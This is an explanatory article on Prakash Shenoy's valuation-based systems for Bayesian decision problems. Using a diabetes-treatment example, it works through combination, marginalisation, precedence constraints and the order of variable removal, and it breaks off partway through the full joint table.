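# Valuation-based systems for Bayesian decision problems: combination, marginalisation and fusion

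## Decision problems and why their joint tables grow too large

A valuation-based system represents a decision problem as a set of small functions and solves it piece by piece. Each function, or valuation, gives information about a few variables, such as how common a disease is or how much a treatment helps a patient who has it. The two operations are combination, which merges valuations, and marginalisation, which removes a variable from a valuation. Prakash Shenoy, of the University of Kansas School of Business, introduced the framework in 1989 for expert systems, which are computer programs that reason from specialists' knowledge. In 1991 and 1992 he applied it to Bayesian decision problems, in which the decision maker assigns probabilities to whatever is uncertain and ranks the options by the average worth of their results.

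Valuation-based systems are designed to solve decision problems without building a full joint table. Such a table lists every possible combination of choices and events, with a probability and a value for each. It is enough in principle to solve a decision problem, but it soon becomes too long to write out.

### Acts, states and expected utility

*A Fusion Algorithm for Solving Bayesian Decision Problems* (Shenoy, 2013), a 1991 paper that went online in 2013, uses the example of a medical intern who must decide whether to treat a patient for diabetes. The intern's options are called acts. States are the facts that the intern cannot control and may not know, and the two states here are that the patient has diabetes or does not. Ten percent of the intern's patients have the disease. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the decision maker, and the intern's utilities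 fill a table of four cells, one for each combination of act and state.

| Act | Diabetes (probability 0.1) | No diabetes (probability 0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. It is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 for treating and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for not treating. An intern who maximises expected utility and has no other information therefore does not treat the patient.

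If the probability of diabetes is *p* instead of 10%, treating is worth 5 + 5*p* and not treating is worth 10 − 10*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, so evidence about the patient changes the decision only if it raises *p* above 1/3.

In the full problem the intern does get some evidence first, by checking for a blue toe and for glucose in the urine. Of patients with diabetes, 90% have glucose in the urine and 1.4% have a blue toe. Of patients without it, the figures are 1% and 0.6%. These are conditional probabilities: the probability of one thing given that another holds. In symbols, P(*g* | *d*) = 0.9, where *g* stands for glucose and *d* for diabetes. The intern needs the reverse, P(*d* | *g*), and gets it from the definition

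P(*d* | *g*) = P(*d* and *g*) / P(*g*).

Patients with both diabetes and glucose make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of the population, and patients with glucose but no diabetes make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. So P(*d* | *g*) = 0.09 / 0.099, or about 0.91, and the intern should treat. The same calculation for a blue toe gives 0.0014 / 0.0068, or about 0.21. This is about twice the intern's initial probability but still below one third, so a blue toe alone does not justify treatment.

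### Variables, frames and configurations

Handling larger problems requires terms that don't depend on the particular story. The decision maker chooses the value of a decision variable but not that of a random variable. The intern's problem has one decision variable, *T* (treatment), and three random variables, *D* (diabetes), *B* (blue toe) and *G* (glucose).

The frame of a variable is the set of its possible values, exactly one of which is the true value or the chosen act. The frame of *D* is {*d*, ¬*d*}, where ¬ means "not". The frame of a set of variables is the Cartesian product of their separate frames. Each element of this product is called a configuration and gives one value to each variable. The set {*T*, *D*} has four configurations, (*t*, *d*), (*t*, ¬*d*), (¬*t*, *d*) and (¬*t*, ¬*d*), which match the four cells of the utility table. All four variables together have 2 × 2 × 2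 × 2 = 16 configurations.

Projection means dropping coordinates. The configuration (*b*, ¬*g*, *t*, *d*) describes a patient with a blue toe, no glucose, treatment and diabetes, and its projection to {*T*, *D*} is (*t*, *d*). Shenoy writes the projection of a configuration *x* to a smaller set of variables *h* as *x*↓*h*. Projection lets us evaluate a function of a few variables at a configuration of many. For example, the utility of (*b*, ¬*g*, *t*, *d*) is 10 because utility depends only on treatment and diabetes, and its value at (*t*, *d*) is 10.

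By convention, the empty set of variables also has a frame, which contains a single configuration that Shenoy writes as ◆. A function on this frame is just one number. When a calculation has removed every variable from a decision problem, the number that remains is the highest expected utility the decision maker can reach.

The joint table of a problem is a function on the frame of all its variables, with one row per configuration.

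### Decision trees

A decision tree shows each possible course of events as a path from the root to a leaf. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, traces it to the extensive-form games of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose the intern tests only for glucose. The tree then branches first on *G*, next on *T* and last on *D*, and each of its eight leaves carries a utility. The analyst solves it from the leaves backwards, replacing the branches at each random variable by their probability-weighted average and keeping the best branch at each decision variable. Howard Raiffa called this "averaging out and folding back". If glucose is present, treating averages 9.55 and not treating 0.91, so the intern treats. If glucose is absent, the averages are 5.06 and 9.89, so the intern does not treat. Glucose is present with probability 0.099, so the whole tree is worth 0.099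 × 9.55 + 0.901 × 9.89, or 9.855 using unrounded figures, compared with an expected utility of 9 without the test. Treating if glucose is present and not treating otherwise is the intern's strategy, a rule that gives an act for every observation the intern might make.

The tree is easy to read, but drawing it takes some preparation. Its branches follow the order in which the intern learns things, so they require the probability of glucose first, then the probability of diabetes given glucose. Medical knowledge usually comes as the probability of a symptom given a disease, so someone has to use Bayes' rule to reverse the conditioning before drawing the tree. In a problem with many symptoms, that is a large calculation.

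### Influence diagrams

Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised the influence diagram so that an analyst could state a problem without this preparation. It is a graph with a circle for each random variable, a rectangle for each decision variable, and a diamond for the utility function. An arrow into a circle means that the variable's probabilities depend on the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a rectangle shows what the decision maker knows when choosing, and an arrow into the diamond shows what the utility depends on. For the glucose test, the arrows run from *D* to *G*, from *G* to *T*, and from both *D* and *T* to the diamond. To solve the diagram, the analyst deletes the variables one at a time, by a method that Scott Olmsted and Ross Shachter worked out. *D* must be deleted first because the intern never sees it before acting, but an arrow leads from *D* to *G*. The analyst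 reverses that arrow by multiplying P(*D*) by P(*G* | *D*), summing over *D* to get P(*G*), and dividing the product by P(*G*) to get P(*D* | *G*). The analyst then averages the utility over *D*, picks the best value of *T* for each value of *G*, and averages over *G*, which again gives 9.855.

An extra symptom adds one node to the diagram but would double the number of paths in the tree. However, every random variable in the diagram needs a conditional probability distribution, and the analyst has to restore that form after each deletion. This requires division, which valuation-based systems mostly avoid.

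### How fast the joint table grows

With *n* variables of two values each, the joint table has 2ⁿ rows. The intern's four variables give 16 rows, ten variables give 1,024, and twenty give just over a million. Fifty variables, Shenoy's example of a problem too large for any decision tree, give about 1.1 quadrillion. Variables with more than two values make the table even larger. *Graphical Belief Function Models* (Shenoy, 2025), a lecture, describes a ship's captain who wants to estimate how late the ship will arrive. The model has only eight variables, but one has six possible values, one has four and one has three, so there are 2,304 configurations instead of 256.

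The same lecture contains a case of a more serious size. A communication network has 29 nodes in a grid, with 44 links between them that each work 90% of the time. Two further nodes, A and B, connect to the grid by links that work 80% of the time. How reliable is the connection from A to B? Each node is a two-valued variable, so there are 31 of them, and the joint frame has

2³¹ = 2,147,483,648

configurations. At eight bytes per number, a table with one entry for each would fill about 17 gigabytes. A good workstation can hold that much, so 31 variables are not yet hopeless. Ten more would bring the table to about 17.6 terabytes, though, and ten more again to some 18 petabytes. (Shenoy in fact states the network problem with belief functions, which can put weight on sets of configurations as well as on single ones, so a full table would be far larger still.) His software works on small groups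 of variables at a time and puts the reliability at about 64%.

A large joint table is hard to fill in as well as to store, because no doctor or engineer can give a considered opinion on two billion probabilities. Shenoy (1989), in *A Valuation-Based Language for Expert Systems*, accordingly used the joint table to define the right answer, but the program never builds the table.

### Functions that factor

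What makes this possible is that the big function often comes in pieces. A function *f* on a set of variables factors if there are functions *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ on smaller sets *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ such that

*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*↓*h*₁) × … × *f*ₖ(*x*↓*h*ₖ)

for every configuration *x*. To find the value at *x*, one projects *x* to each small set, looks up one number in each small table, and multiplies.

The intern's probabilities have this form. Shenoy assumes that blue toe and glucose are conditionally independent given diabetes, which means that once the intern knows whether the patient has diabetes, either symptom is no further guide to the other. It follows that

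P(*b*, *g*, *d*) = P(*d*) × P(*b* | *d*) × P(*g* | *d*) = 0.1 × 0.014 × 0.9 = 0.00126,

and likewise for the other seven configurations of *B*, *G* and *D*. On a problem this small factoring saves nothing. The three small tables have 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 entries and the joint table has 8. But suppose there were 30 symptoms of the same kind. The small tables would then have 2 + 30 × 4 = 122 entries between them, against 2,147,483,648 in the joint table.

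Storing small tables is of little use if solving the problem starts by multiplying them all together, but sometimes this step is unnecessary. Finding how common the thirtieth symptom is from the joint table means adding up 2³⁰ entries, over a billion. But whether or not the patient has diabetes, the probabilities of each other symptom's two values add up to one, so the other 29 symptom tables drop out of the sum. The answer is then 0.1 times the symptom's probability with diabetes plus 0.9 times its probability without, which takes two multiplications and an addition. Calculating on a few variables at a time like this is called local computation.

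Factoring does not guarantee that local computation will help. If the intern observed all 30 symptoms before choosing, a strategy would have to name an act for each of 2³⁰ possible observations, so writing it out in full would take about a billion rows, whatever method produced it. Shenoy concedes that even with two symptoms, solving the diabetes problem requires the table of all four variables. *D* occurs in every small function, so all of them must be combined before *D* can be removed.

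Local computation helps more in his other medical example. A disease causes a pathological state, which causes a symptom; the doctor sees the symptom and decides whether to treat. Of patients with the disease, 80% have the pathological state, and of patients with that state, 70% show the symptom. The disease affects the symptom only through the pathological state, so the functions form a chain, and the solution never handles more than three of the four variables at once. The savings from local computation therefore depend more on which variables share a function than on how many variables there are.

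The factors can be any tables whose product is the joint distribution, and need not be conditional probabilities. Shenoy's *Valuation-Based Systems for Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1992) presents this as the main difference from influence diagrams, which rest on conditional independence and accept only conditional probabilities. Utility functions can also be split into smaller functions, but these may be terms of a sum, and sums are harder to incorporate.

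### Where the framework came from

The idea of working on a few variables at a time is older than valuation-based systems. Umberto Bertelè and Francesco Brioschi's book *Nonserial Dynamic Programming* (1972) dealt with optimising a function of many variables by eliminating them one after another, when the function is made up of parts that each involve only a few of them. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter did something similar for probabilities in 1988, for use in expert systems.

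Shenoy began with belief functions, a generalisation of probability due to Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. His *Publications* lists a first paper with Shafer in 1986 on passing belief functions through a network by local computation, and a longer one in 1987 with Shafer and Khaled Mellouli. In the 1989 paper, Shenoy left "valuation" undefined, requiring only that valuations could be combined and marginalised. He offered the resulting language as a replacement for the if-then rules of the expert systems of the day. He argued that those rules made it hard to detect contradictions, withdraw a default assumption after it had failed, or handle uncertainty. Probabilities, belief functions and true-or-false constraints were all special cases of the new language.

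In 1990 Shenoy and Shafer published three axioms under which local computation gives correct answers for both probabilities and belief functions. Shenoy (1991) extended the framework to discrete optimisation, where marginalising a variable means taking a maximum or a minimum instead of a sum. Solving a decision problem requires summing over the variables outside the decision maker's control and maximising over the decision maker's choices. The fusion algorithm of 1991 includes both operations, and the 1992 paper presented the method in *Operations Research*.

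## Valuation networks: how a decision problem is written down

A decision problem in a valuation-based system has six components: decision variables, random variables, a frame for each variable, utility valuations, probability valuations and precedence constraints. A utility valuation assigns a real number, the utility, to every configuration of its domain, while a probability valuation assigns a number between 0 and 1. A precedence constraint specifies whether the decision maker will know the value of a random variable when making a decision. The valuation network is a graph of the variables, valuations and precedence constraints, without the frames or the numbers.

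### The diabetes problem in full

The intern sees both symptoms before deciding whether to treat, but does not know whether the patient has diabetes. Shenoy writes the problem as follows.

| Ingredient | In the diabetes problem | In the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Decision variables | *T* | Rectangle |
| Random variables | *B*, *G*, *D* | Circles |
| Frames | {*t*, ¬*t*}, {*b*, ¬*b*}, {*g*, ¬*g*}, {*d*, ¬*d*} | Not shown |
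| Utility valuations | π on {*T*, *D*} | Diamond |
| Probability valuations | ρ on {*D*}, μ on {*B*, *D*}, ν on {*G*, *D*} | Triangles |
| Precedence constraints | *B* → *T*, *G* → *T*, *T* → *D* | Arrows |

All four valuations have *D* in their domain, so a single table can hold their 14 numbers.

| Valuation | *d* | ¬*d* |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| μ at *b* | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| μ at ¬*b* | 0.986 | 0.994 |
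| ν at *g* | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| ν at ¬*g* | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| π at *t* | 10 | 5 |
| π at ¬*t* | 0 | 10 |

In the graph, a plain line joins each valuation to every variable in its domain. *D* has lines to all four valuations, and *B*, *G* and *T* have one line each. The graph has eight nodes, seven lines and three arrows. An influence diagram of the same problem needs only five nodes and six arrows, because it has no separate nodes for the probability tables. Bielza and Shenoy concede in *A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems* (1999) that the extra nodes probably make large valuation networks more confusing to read.

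In an influence diagram, an arrow from *T* to *D* would mean that treatment changes the probability of diabetes, but in the valuation network it means only that the intern does not know *D* when choosing *T*. Only the triangles and their lines show which variables each probability depends on.

### What the decision maker knows, and when

For a random variable *R* and a decision *A*, *R* → *A* means that the decision maker will know *R* before choosing *A*, and *A* → *R* means that the decision maker will learn *R* only after choosing *A*, or never. Shenoy then writes *X* > *Y*, meaning *X* comes before *Y*, whenever a path of arrows leads from *X* to *Y*. In the diabetes problem, *B* > *T* and *T* > *D*, so *B* > *D*. Neither symptom comes before the other, which is not a problem.

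The relation > has to be a partial order, which rules out any variable coming before itself. Suppose the intern must also decide whether to refer the patient to a foot specialist (*F*), and someone writes down four constraints:

- *G* → *T*: the intern has the glucose result when choosing the treatment.
- *T* → *B*: the intern looks at the toe only after choosing the treatment.
- *B* → *F*: the intern has seen the toe when deciding on the referral.
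- *F* → *G*: the glucose result arrives only after the referral.

Each constraint is reasonable alone. Together they put *G* before itself, and no timetable can satisfy all four.

Perfect recall is a separate condition, which requires that either *R* > *A* or *A* > *R* for every random variable *R* and every decision *A*. Removing the arrow *B* → *T* from the diabetes problem violates it. The remaining relation is still a partial order, but it doesn't specify whether the intern has seen the toe, so we can't determine which treatment rules are possible.

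The name makes more sense with two decisions. Suppose a day intern sees the glucose result and chooses the treatment. A night intern then chooses the dose (*Q*), knowing the treatment but not the result. The arrows *G* → *T* and *T* → *Q* give *G* > *Q*, which wrongly implies that the night intern knows the result. Adding *Q* → *G* to correct this creates a loop. A valuation network therefore cannot represent a decision maker, or a team, that loses information between decisions. Some later graphical methods can.

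In 1991 Shenoy treated perfect recall as another name for the "no-forgetting" condition on influence diagrams, but by 1999 Bielza and Shenoy distinguished the two. No-forgetting puts all the decisions in a single sequence, whereas perfect recall only orders each decision relative to each random variable. If the intern chose a diet as well as a treatment, both after seeing the symptoms and before learning about the disease, an influence diagram would need to show which choice came first. A valuation network would not need to, which leaves more freedom in choosing the order in which to remove variables.

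### Strategies

A strategy has one rule for each decision. Shenoy writes Pr(*A*) for the set of random variables that come before a decision *A*, and the rule for *A* is a function from the frame of Pr(*A*) to the frame of *A*.

For the intern, Pr(*T*) = {*B*, *G*}. There are four symptom patterns and two acts for each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 strategies. They include always treating, never treating, treating only patients with glucose, and treating only patients with a blue toe and no glucose. Three symptoms of two values each would give 2⁸ = 256 strategies, and five would give 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

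With several decisions, the number of strategies is the product of the number of rules for each decision. Adding a choice between two diets, with the same symptoms known, would give 16 × 16 = 256 strategies. The rule for a later decision does not need to depend on earlier acts, because the strategy already determines those acts from the observations.

### Reducing everything to one decision and one random variable

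The probability valuations need not be conditional probabilities, so something else has to settle what they mean. Shenoy does this by translating every problem into a canonical problem. This has one decision variable, one random variable, one utility valuation and one probability valuation, and the decision maker learns the value of the random variable only after acting. For each act *a*, the probabilities of the states *r* must sum to one:

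Σ*ᵣ* ρ(*a*, *r*) = 1.

It is the familiar table of acts and states, except that the probabilities can depend on the act.

In the translation, each strategy of the original problem becomes one act, and each configuration of all the random variables becomes one state. The diabetes problem turns into a table of 16 acts and 8 states, with 128 cells. Take the strategy of treating exactly when there is glucose, and the state (*b*, ¬*g*, *d*). There is no glucose, so the patient goes untreated and the utility is π(¬*t*, *d*) = 0. The probability is

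ρ(*d*) × μ(*b*, *d*) × ν(¬*g*, *d*) = 0.1 × 0.014 × 0.10 = 0.00014.

Once the table is full, the best act is the one with the highest expected utility, which here is the strategy just described. This method is impractical for larger problems, since even five symptoms would require a table with over four billion rows. The canonical problem serves to define the correct answer, as the joint table does for probabilities.

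The translation makes sense only if the numbers it produces are probabilities. Shenoy calls a representation well defined if the product of all its probability valuations, summed over the configurations *y* of the random variables, equals one for every configuration *x* of the decisions that appear in the product:

Σ*ᵧ* (ρ₁ × … × ρₙ)(*x*, *y*) = 1 for every *x*.

In the diabetes problem, no probability valuation has *T* in its domain, so there is only one sum to check, and its eight terms add up to one.

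When a probability valuation includes a decision, this test is not enough. Suppose a table on {*T*, *G*} gives glucose a probability of 0.9 if the intern treats and 0.1 if not. The numbers sum to one for each act. But the intern sees *G* before choosing *T*, so can follow the strategy of treating exactly when there is glucose. Under that strategy, the relevant entries are 0.9 for treatment with glucose and 0.9 for no treatment without it, so the "probabilities" sum to 1.8.

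The table makes no sense, because treatment cannot affect a result that the intern has already seen. The 1992 paper *A Decision Calculus for Belief Functions in Valuation-Based Systems* (Xu, 2013) lists a condition that excludes it, namely that a decision in the domain of a probability valuation must come before at least one of the random variables there. The condition does not catch every such case. Suppose the same table is multiplied by a 70% chance of later recovery, whatever the treatment, and the product is stored as one valuation on *T*, *G* and recovery. This valuation meets the condition because *T* comes before recovery, but the strategy's total is still 1.8. The canonical problem needs a total of one under every strategy, which is a stronger requirement than a total of one under every fixed act.

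### Factors that are not conditional probabilities

The following set of factors is well defined, although none of its tables is a conditional probability. Four colleagues, *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, sit in a circle, and each is for or against a proposal. Each talks only to the two people alongside, so there are four probability valuations, on {*W*, *X*}, {*X*, *Y*}, {*Y*, *Z*} and {*Z*, *W*}. On the first three pairs, the value is 1 if the two people agree and 1/2 if they disagree. On {*Z*, *W*}, the values are 8/41 and 4/41 respectively.

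Of the 16 configurations, two have no disagreement between neighbours, twelve have two disagreements and two have four. The products therefore sum to

8/41 × (2 × 1 + 12 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/16) = 8/41 × 41/8 = 1.

Yet if we fix *W*'s view in the table on {*W*, *X*}, the values for *X* add up to 1.5. The tables measure how strongly neighbours tend to agree, and only their product is a probability distribution.

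Such factors also appear in decision problems. In an example from Bielza and Shenoy, an electricity company may test the components of an advanced reactor before deciding whether to build it. For each level of reactor performance, their table lists the probabilities of the actual test results and a value of 1 for "no result", so the values sum to 2. A separate valuation, containing only zeros and ones, allows "no result" only when the company skips the test, and combining the tables restores the correct conditional probabilities. The table for the test result therefore involves only two variables, whereas an influence diagram needs one with three. However, they admit that it is hard to say what the smaller table means, and so hard for an expert to supply its numbers.

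An analyst can easily produce an ill-defined set by accident. If the analyst leaves ρ out of the diabetes problem, μ and ν still cover all three random variables, but their products sum to 2. Halving every product brings the sum to 1 but amounts to assuming that half of all patients have diabetes. Counting the same information twice also makes the set ill-defined. If the analyst keeps ρ, μ and ν and adds a table of the correct probabilities of diabetes given the glucose result, which already follow from ρ and ν, the products sum to about 0.964 instead of 1.

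### Factorisation and conditional independence

An influence diagram encodes claims of conditional independence, mostly through missing arrows, while a valuation network encodes the claim that the joint distribution is a product of functions on the domains shown. These claims are closely related because conditional independence is itself a kind of factorisation. *Valuation Networks and Conditional Independence*, a 1993 paper (Shenoy, 2013), defines it that way. Let *r*, *s* and *v* be disjoint sets of variables. Then *r* and *s* are conditionally independent given *v* if the joint valuation on all three sets is a product α × β, where α has the domain *r* ∪ *v* and β has the domain *s* ∪ *v*. In the diabetes problem, taking α = ρ × μ and β = ν shows that blue toe and glucose are conditionally independent given diabetes.

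We can read conditional independence from the paths in a valuation network. Once we sum out the random variables that are not in *r*, *s* or *v*, the sets *r* and *s* are conditionally independent given *v* if every remaining path from *r* to *s* passes through *v*. Shenoy (1994) proves this in *Representing Conditional Independence Relations by Valuation Networks*. If *v* blocks every path, no single valuation involves both *r* and *s*, so we can multiply all the valuations that involve *r* into one function and all the rest into another. This is the factorisation in the definition. The only path from *B* to *G* runs through μ, *D* and ν, so *D* blocks it.

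A valuation network can express the ring of colleagues directly, but an influence diagram cannot. In the ring, *X* and *Z* are independent given *W* and *Y*, and *W* and *Y* are independent given *X* and *Z*. To draw an influence diagram, the analyst has to put the four in some order, say *W*, *X*, *Z*, *Y*, and calculate a conditional distribution for each. If *W* is in favour, the probability that *Z* is too is 5/7 when *X* is in favour and 8/13 when *X* is against, because colleagues *X* and *Z* both talk to *Y*. *Z* therefore needs arrows from both *W* and *X*, and its table covers three variables although no original table covered more than two. The influence diagram still gives the right probabilities, but the arrow from *X* to *Z* hides their independence given *W* and *Y*. In worse cases, according to a result of Ur and Paz that Shenoy cites, representing the independencies in one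 undirected graph takes an exponential number of directed graphs.

Factorisation can even convey information when there is no conditional independence at all. Shenoy describes the correspondence between the two as one-to-one, but this is too strong. Suppose three two-valued variables have a joint distribution that is a product of three tables, one for each pair. In general no two of the variables are independent, whether or not we know the third. But the factorisation still restricts the eight joint probabilities. If 1 and 0 stand for the two values, then

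*p*(000) × *p*(011) × *p*(101) × *p*(110) = *p*(111) × *p*(100) × *p*(010) × *p*(001),

because each entry of each pair table occurs exactly once on either side. A valuation network distinguishes this case from a single table on all three variables by showing three triangles instead of one. The arrows of an influence diagram are the same in both cases.

An advantage of influence diagrams is that their arrows identify conditional probabilities. Suppose tight shoes can also cause a blue toe, and are equally common among diabetics and non-diabetics. An influence diagram shows that the two causes are independent, because it has arrows to *B* from diabetes and from tight shoes but none between them. In a plain valuation network, a single triangle joins all three variables. The graph does not show that the causes are independent, because summing out *B* could leave any function of them.

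Shenoy deals with this by adding arrowheads. If a valuation is a conditional probability for *B*, the line from the valuation to *B* becomes an arrow. A reader then knows that summing out *B* leaves a table of ones, which can be dropped along with the link between the causes. With arrows, a valuation network can represent every independence that an undirected graph or a directed acyclic graph can. It still cannot represent an independence that holds only for some values of a variable, as when two symptoms are unrelated in healthy patients but linked in sick ones.

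## Combination and marginalisation of probabilities and utilities

We use combination and marginalisation to find the highest expected utility, and a strategy that achieves it, without the canonical problem's list of every strategy. We first multiply all the valuations into one joint valuation, then remove the variables one at a time until a single number remains.

### Combination

Let α be a valuation on a set of variables *h*, let β be a valuation on a set *g*, and let at least one of them be a probability valuation. Their combination, α ⊗ β, is a valuation on *h* ∪ *g* with

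(α ⊗ β)(*x*) = α(*x*↓*h*) × β(*x*↓*g*)

for every configuration *x* of *h* ∪ *g*. The arrows denote projection, as before. In the diabetes problem, ρ ⊗ μ has the domain {*B*, *D*}. Its value at (*b*, *d*) is 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.0014, the probability that a patient has both diabetes and a blue toe. Combining ρ with the utilities π gives a valuation on {*T*, *D*}:

| ρ ⊗ π | *d* | ¬*d* |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | 1 | 4.5 |
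| ¬*t* | 0 | 9 |

The entry for treating a healthy patient is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is a utility multiplied by the probability of receiving it.

Two probability valuations combine into a probability valuation, while a probability valuation and a utility valuation combine into a utility valuation. The joint valuation of a decision problem is therefore always a utility valuation. Since multiplication is commutative and associative, the four valuations π, ρ, μ and ν give the same joint valuation in whatever order we combine them. We multiply two utility valuations if the whole utility function is a product but add them if it is a sum, which causes complications that the intern's single utility valuation avoids. Belief functions need a different formula, Dempster's rule.

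### Marginalisation

Removing a variable from a valuation on *h* leaves a valuation on the other variables in *h*. Let *c* be a configuration of those others. For a random variable *R*, marginalisation adds up the entries that differ only in *R*:

α↓(*h* − {*R*})(*c*) = Σ*ᵣ* α(*c*, *r*).

For a decision variable *A*, it keeps the largest of the entries that differ only in *A*:

α↓(*h* − {*A*})(*c*) = max*ₐ* α(*c*, *a*).

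Summing *D* out of ρ ⊗ μ gives 0.0014 + 0.0054 = 0.0068 at *b*, the proportion of patients with a blue toe. Summing *D* out of ρ ⊗ π gives expected utilities of 5.5 for treating and 9 for not treating. Maximising over *T* then gives 9.

The variable alone determines whether to use the sum or the maximum, so the same sum removes *D* from tables of probabilities and utilities. Shenoy allows the maximum only on utility valuations, since an intern has no reason to prefer the act that maximises an entry in a probability table. *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 2013) uses a single operator for the sum and the maximum, and applies it to probabilities as well. This does no harm, because the paper's method maximises over a decision only after removing everything the decision can influence. By then the probabilities are the same for every act, so the maximum is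 their common value.

Shenoy's 1991 definition restricts probability valuations to numbers between 0 and 1, but it should allow any non-negative number, because summing out a variable can give values above 1. In the ring of four colleagues, combining the tables on {*X*, *Y*} and {*Y*, *Z*} and summing out *Y* gives 1 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.25 whenever *X* and *Z* agree. The product of all the remaining tables is still a probability distribution, so these larger values cause no error.

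### Three lemmas about the order of removal

Shenoy states three lemmas, without proof, about removing two variables from the same valuation:

1. Two decision variables can go in either order.
2. Two random variables can go in either order.
3. For a decision variable *A* and a random variable *R*, removing *A* first gives a result at least as large as removing *R* first:

Σ*ᵣ* max*ₐ* α(*c*, *a*, *r*) ≥ max*ₐ* Σ*ᵣ* α(*c*, *a*, *r*).

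The first two hold because removing two decisions in either order leaves the largest entry over all pairs of acts, and removing two random variables in either order leaves the total over all pairs of values.

To prove the third, take any act *a*. For each value *r*, the entry α(*c*, *a*, *r*) is at most the largest entry for that *r*. Adding up over *r* gives

Σ*ᵣ* α(*c*, *a*, *r*) ≤ Σ*ᵣ* max*ₐ′* α(*c*, *a′*, *r*).

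The right-hand side does not depend on *a*, so the inequality also holds for the act with the largest sum on the left, which proves the lemma. The two sides are equal only if one act is best for every value of *R*.

The order of marginalisation can change the result even with only two variables, disease and treatment. In the table for ρ ⊗ π, maximising over *T* first keeps 1 for patients with diabetes and 9 for patients without it, which sum to 10. Summing over *D* first and then maximising over *T* gives 9, as above.

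Maximising first lets the act depend on the disease. An intern who knew exactly which patients had diabetes, and treated only those, would have an expected utility of 10. Without that knowledge, the intern can expect 9. Knowing the disease is therefore worth 1 unit of utility, and a perfect test would be worth having if using it reduced utility by less than that.

The inequality also follows from comparing the available rules. An intern who knows whether the patient is sick can choose among four: always treat, never treat, treat only the sick, or treat only the healthy. An intern who does not know can choose only between the first two. The best of the four rules is at least as good as the best of these two, because the four include both.

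This interpretation requires that the act does not affect the random variable. In the earlier senseless table, treatment changes a glucose result that the intern has already seen. If every utility in that table is 1, summing over *G* first gives 1 for either act. Maximising first gives 1.8, as before, although no outcome is worth more than 1. The inequality still holds arithmetically, but the extra 0.8 is not the value of any information.

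Yuan, Wu and Hansen (2012), in *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search*, include that condition in their version of the result and apply the inequality to decision problems. In one problem, an agent in a maze must choose a series of moves without seeing where it is. Each of its four sensors for neighbouring walls misses a wall 10% of the time. The best move can depend on every earlier reading, so the decision rules become enormous. If the agent could see its location, the earlier readings would no longer matter and the problem would be much easier. By the inequality, the value of this easier problem is an upper bound on the value of the real one. A search program can then discard any choice whose upper bound is below the value another choice is already known to achieve.

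### How precedence constraints fix the order

The order in which we remove variables can change the answer. When we maximise over a decision, the act can depend on any variable still in the table, so the random variables left should be exactly those the decision maker knows by then. Shenoy's rule is therefore to remove *Y* before *X* whenever *X* > *Y*. At each step, we remove a variable that precedes none of the others still left, so the calculation runs backwards in time.

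The diabetes problem shows how much the order of removal matters. The results below all come from the same joint valuation, with only that order changed.

| Order of removal | What the act can depend on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, *D*, *G*, *B* | Disease and both symptoms | 10 |
| *D*, *T*, *G*, *B* | Both symptoms | 9.855 |
| *D*, *B*, *T*, *G* | Glucose only | 9.855 |
| *D*, *G*, *T*, *B* | Blue toe only | 9 |
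| *D*, *G*, *B*, *T* | Nothing | 9 |

The constraints *B* → *T*, *G* → *T* and *T* → *D* permit only two orders, the second one in the table and *D*, *T*, *B*, *G*. Each of the other orders gives the correct solution to a different problem, in which the intern has different information.

In general, the constraints permit several orders of marginalisation, and Shenoy needs them all to give the same result. Repeatedly swapping adjacent variables that the constraints leave unordered can turn any permitted order into any other. Perfect recall fixes the order between each decision and each random variable, so the swapped variables must be two decisions or two random variables. By the first two lemmas, these swaps don't change the result.

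This argument fails without perfect recall. If we delete the arrow *G* → *T* from the diabetes problem, the remaining constraints permit two orders, *D*, *T*, *G*, *B* and *D*, *G*, *T*, *B*. The first gives 9.855 and the second gives 9, and the network does not determine which is right.

Decision problems are an awkward case for the general framework because the order in which variables are removed can matter. In his 2025 lecture, Shenoy lists order independence as a property of marginalisation and includes Bayesian decision theory among the subjects the framework covers. The property holds for any order when only probabilities are involved, since every step is a sum, but in decision problems it holds only among the permitted orders.

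The restriction can also increase the computation needed to solve a problem. If the intern saw no symptoms, we could remove *B* and *G* first, each from its own small table, and never handle more than two variables at once. Because the intern does see them, we must remove *D* first, which requires the table of all four variables. *From influence diagrams to multi-operator cluster DAGs* (2012) measures this effect by the constrained induced width, the size of the largest group of variables that arises under the best permitted order. The upper bound on the computation grows exponentially with this width.

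### The diabetes problem solved by the full table

The first step is to combine all four valuations. The probability in each row below is the product of ρ, μ and ν, and the last column is that probability times the utility π.

| *B* | *G* | *T* | *D* | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | *g* | *t* | *d* | 0.00126 | 10 | 0.0126 |
| *b* | *g* | *t* | ¬*d* | 0.000054 | 5 | 0.00027 |
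| *b* | *g* | ¬*t* | *d* | 0.00126 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | *g* | ¬*t* | ¬*d* | 0.000054 | 10 | 0.00054 |
| *b* | ¬*g* | *t* | *d* | 0.00014 | 10 | 0.0014 |
| *b* | ¬*g* | *t* | ¬*d* | 0.005346 | 5 | 0.02673 |
| *b* | ¬*g* | ¬*t* | *d* | 0.00014 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | ¬*g* | ¬*t* | ¬*d* | 0.005346 | 10 | 0.05346 |
| ¬*b* | *g* | *t* | *d* | 0.08874 | 10 | 0.8874 |
| ¬*b* | *g* | *t* | ¬*d* | 0.008946 | 5 | 0.04473 |
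| ¬*b* | *g* | ¬*t* | *d* | 0.08874 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬*b* | *g* | ¬*t* | ¬*d* | 0.008946 | 10 | 0.08946 |
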